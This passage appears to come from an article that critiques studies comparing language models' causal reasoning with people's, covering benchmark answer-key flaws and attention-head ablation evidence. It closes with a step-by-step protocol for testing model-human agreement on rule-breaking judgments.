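The answer key may also be wrong. In one problem, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The expected answer is that the coffee gets colder, and 79% of people chose it. When "coffee" was replaced with "stew", fewer than 1% chose "colder". People may have assumed that Ali was about to heat the stew, which would make "warmer" a sensible answer. HCR-Bench's rewritten stories kept their old answers, so those answers may no longer be right.

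Carelessness doesn't explain the human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people (49 according to the methods section) and repeated questions that participants had got wrong. The researchers estimated that people were 3.8 times as likely to get a question wrong if they had got it wrong the first time.

To find out where the similarity comes from, they examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. The method had three steps:

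1. For each problem, write three versions that change the right answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south", and three that shouldn't, for example by replacing "painting" with "mountain".
2. Copy a head's activity from one of these versions into the model while it processes the original problem, and measure how much its answer changes. This shows whether the head responds more to the abstract relation or to the particular content.
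3. Switch off the heads of each kind and measure how well the model still matches people.

Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the match between models and people much more than switching off the abstract heads, which reduced it less than switching off random heads. These results held across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because they match patterns in the content of a problem, and that people's everyday causal reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

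The first conclusion has some support, but the content-sensitive heads may also be more important in general. Switching them off reduced accuracy more, and they tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything that follows. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would be a fairer test. The conclusion about people is weaker because the researchers couldn't switch off parts of a person's reasoning. Their evidence is that people make similar mistakes, which different processes could also produce.

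### A testing protocol

The steps below apply these checks to a test of whether a model shares people's causal judgments about rule-breaking.

1. Fix the claim. Name the model, its settings and the group of people, and say whether the claim concerns the same answers, the same sensitivity or the same process. For example: "When this model gives its own verdict in English, breaking a rule changes its ratings in the same direction as US adults' ratings, both when the outcome needs two events and when either is enough." Decide in advance what result would count against it.

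2. Write crossed stories. Invent 16 new settings and write each in the eight versions described earlier for the motion detector. Vary who breaks the rule, so that it isn't always the more senior person or the one the story mentions first.

3. Collect both sets of answers under matched conditions. Use the same text, answer options, comprehension questions and exclusion rules. Show each person only one version of a story, and start a new conversation with the model for every question. Reverse the question and the order of the answers equally often for both. With 50 yes/no answers to each version, this takes 6,400 human answers, or 800 people who each judge eight stories. Averaged over the settings, the difference between two versions then has a standard error of up to 2.5 points. For a reversal, which is a difference between two such differences, it is up to 3.5 points. Both will be larger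 if the effect varies between settings.

4. Estimate the noise ceiling from the variation in both the human answers and the model's. For a claim about people in general, also survey a second group and use its agreement with the first as the target.

5. Compare the effect of each feature on people and on the model, separately for each causal structure. Report these effects alongside the overall gap between their answers.

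6. Pit rival rules against each other. These could include always naming the rule-breaker, naming whoever acted last, and the necessity-sufficiency account. Check that they make different predictions for the stories, then find out which one best predicts people's answers and which best predicts the model's.

7. Predict held-out cases. Before collecting the answers, use the best rules to predict judgments about a kind of story that played no part in choosing them. For example, three people could enter the room when the detector needs only two. Nobody's presence is then necessary. If the other two are each imagined as present with probability 0.9, the necessity-sufficiency account gives Billy a strength of 0.10 when he breaks the rule and 0.89 when he doesn't. A model that always blames the rule-breaker will rate him higher for breaking it. So will a model that has only learned to blame him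 whenever a story says that the detector needs two people.
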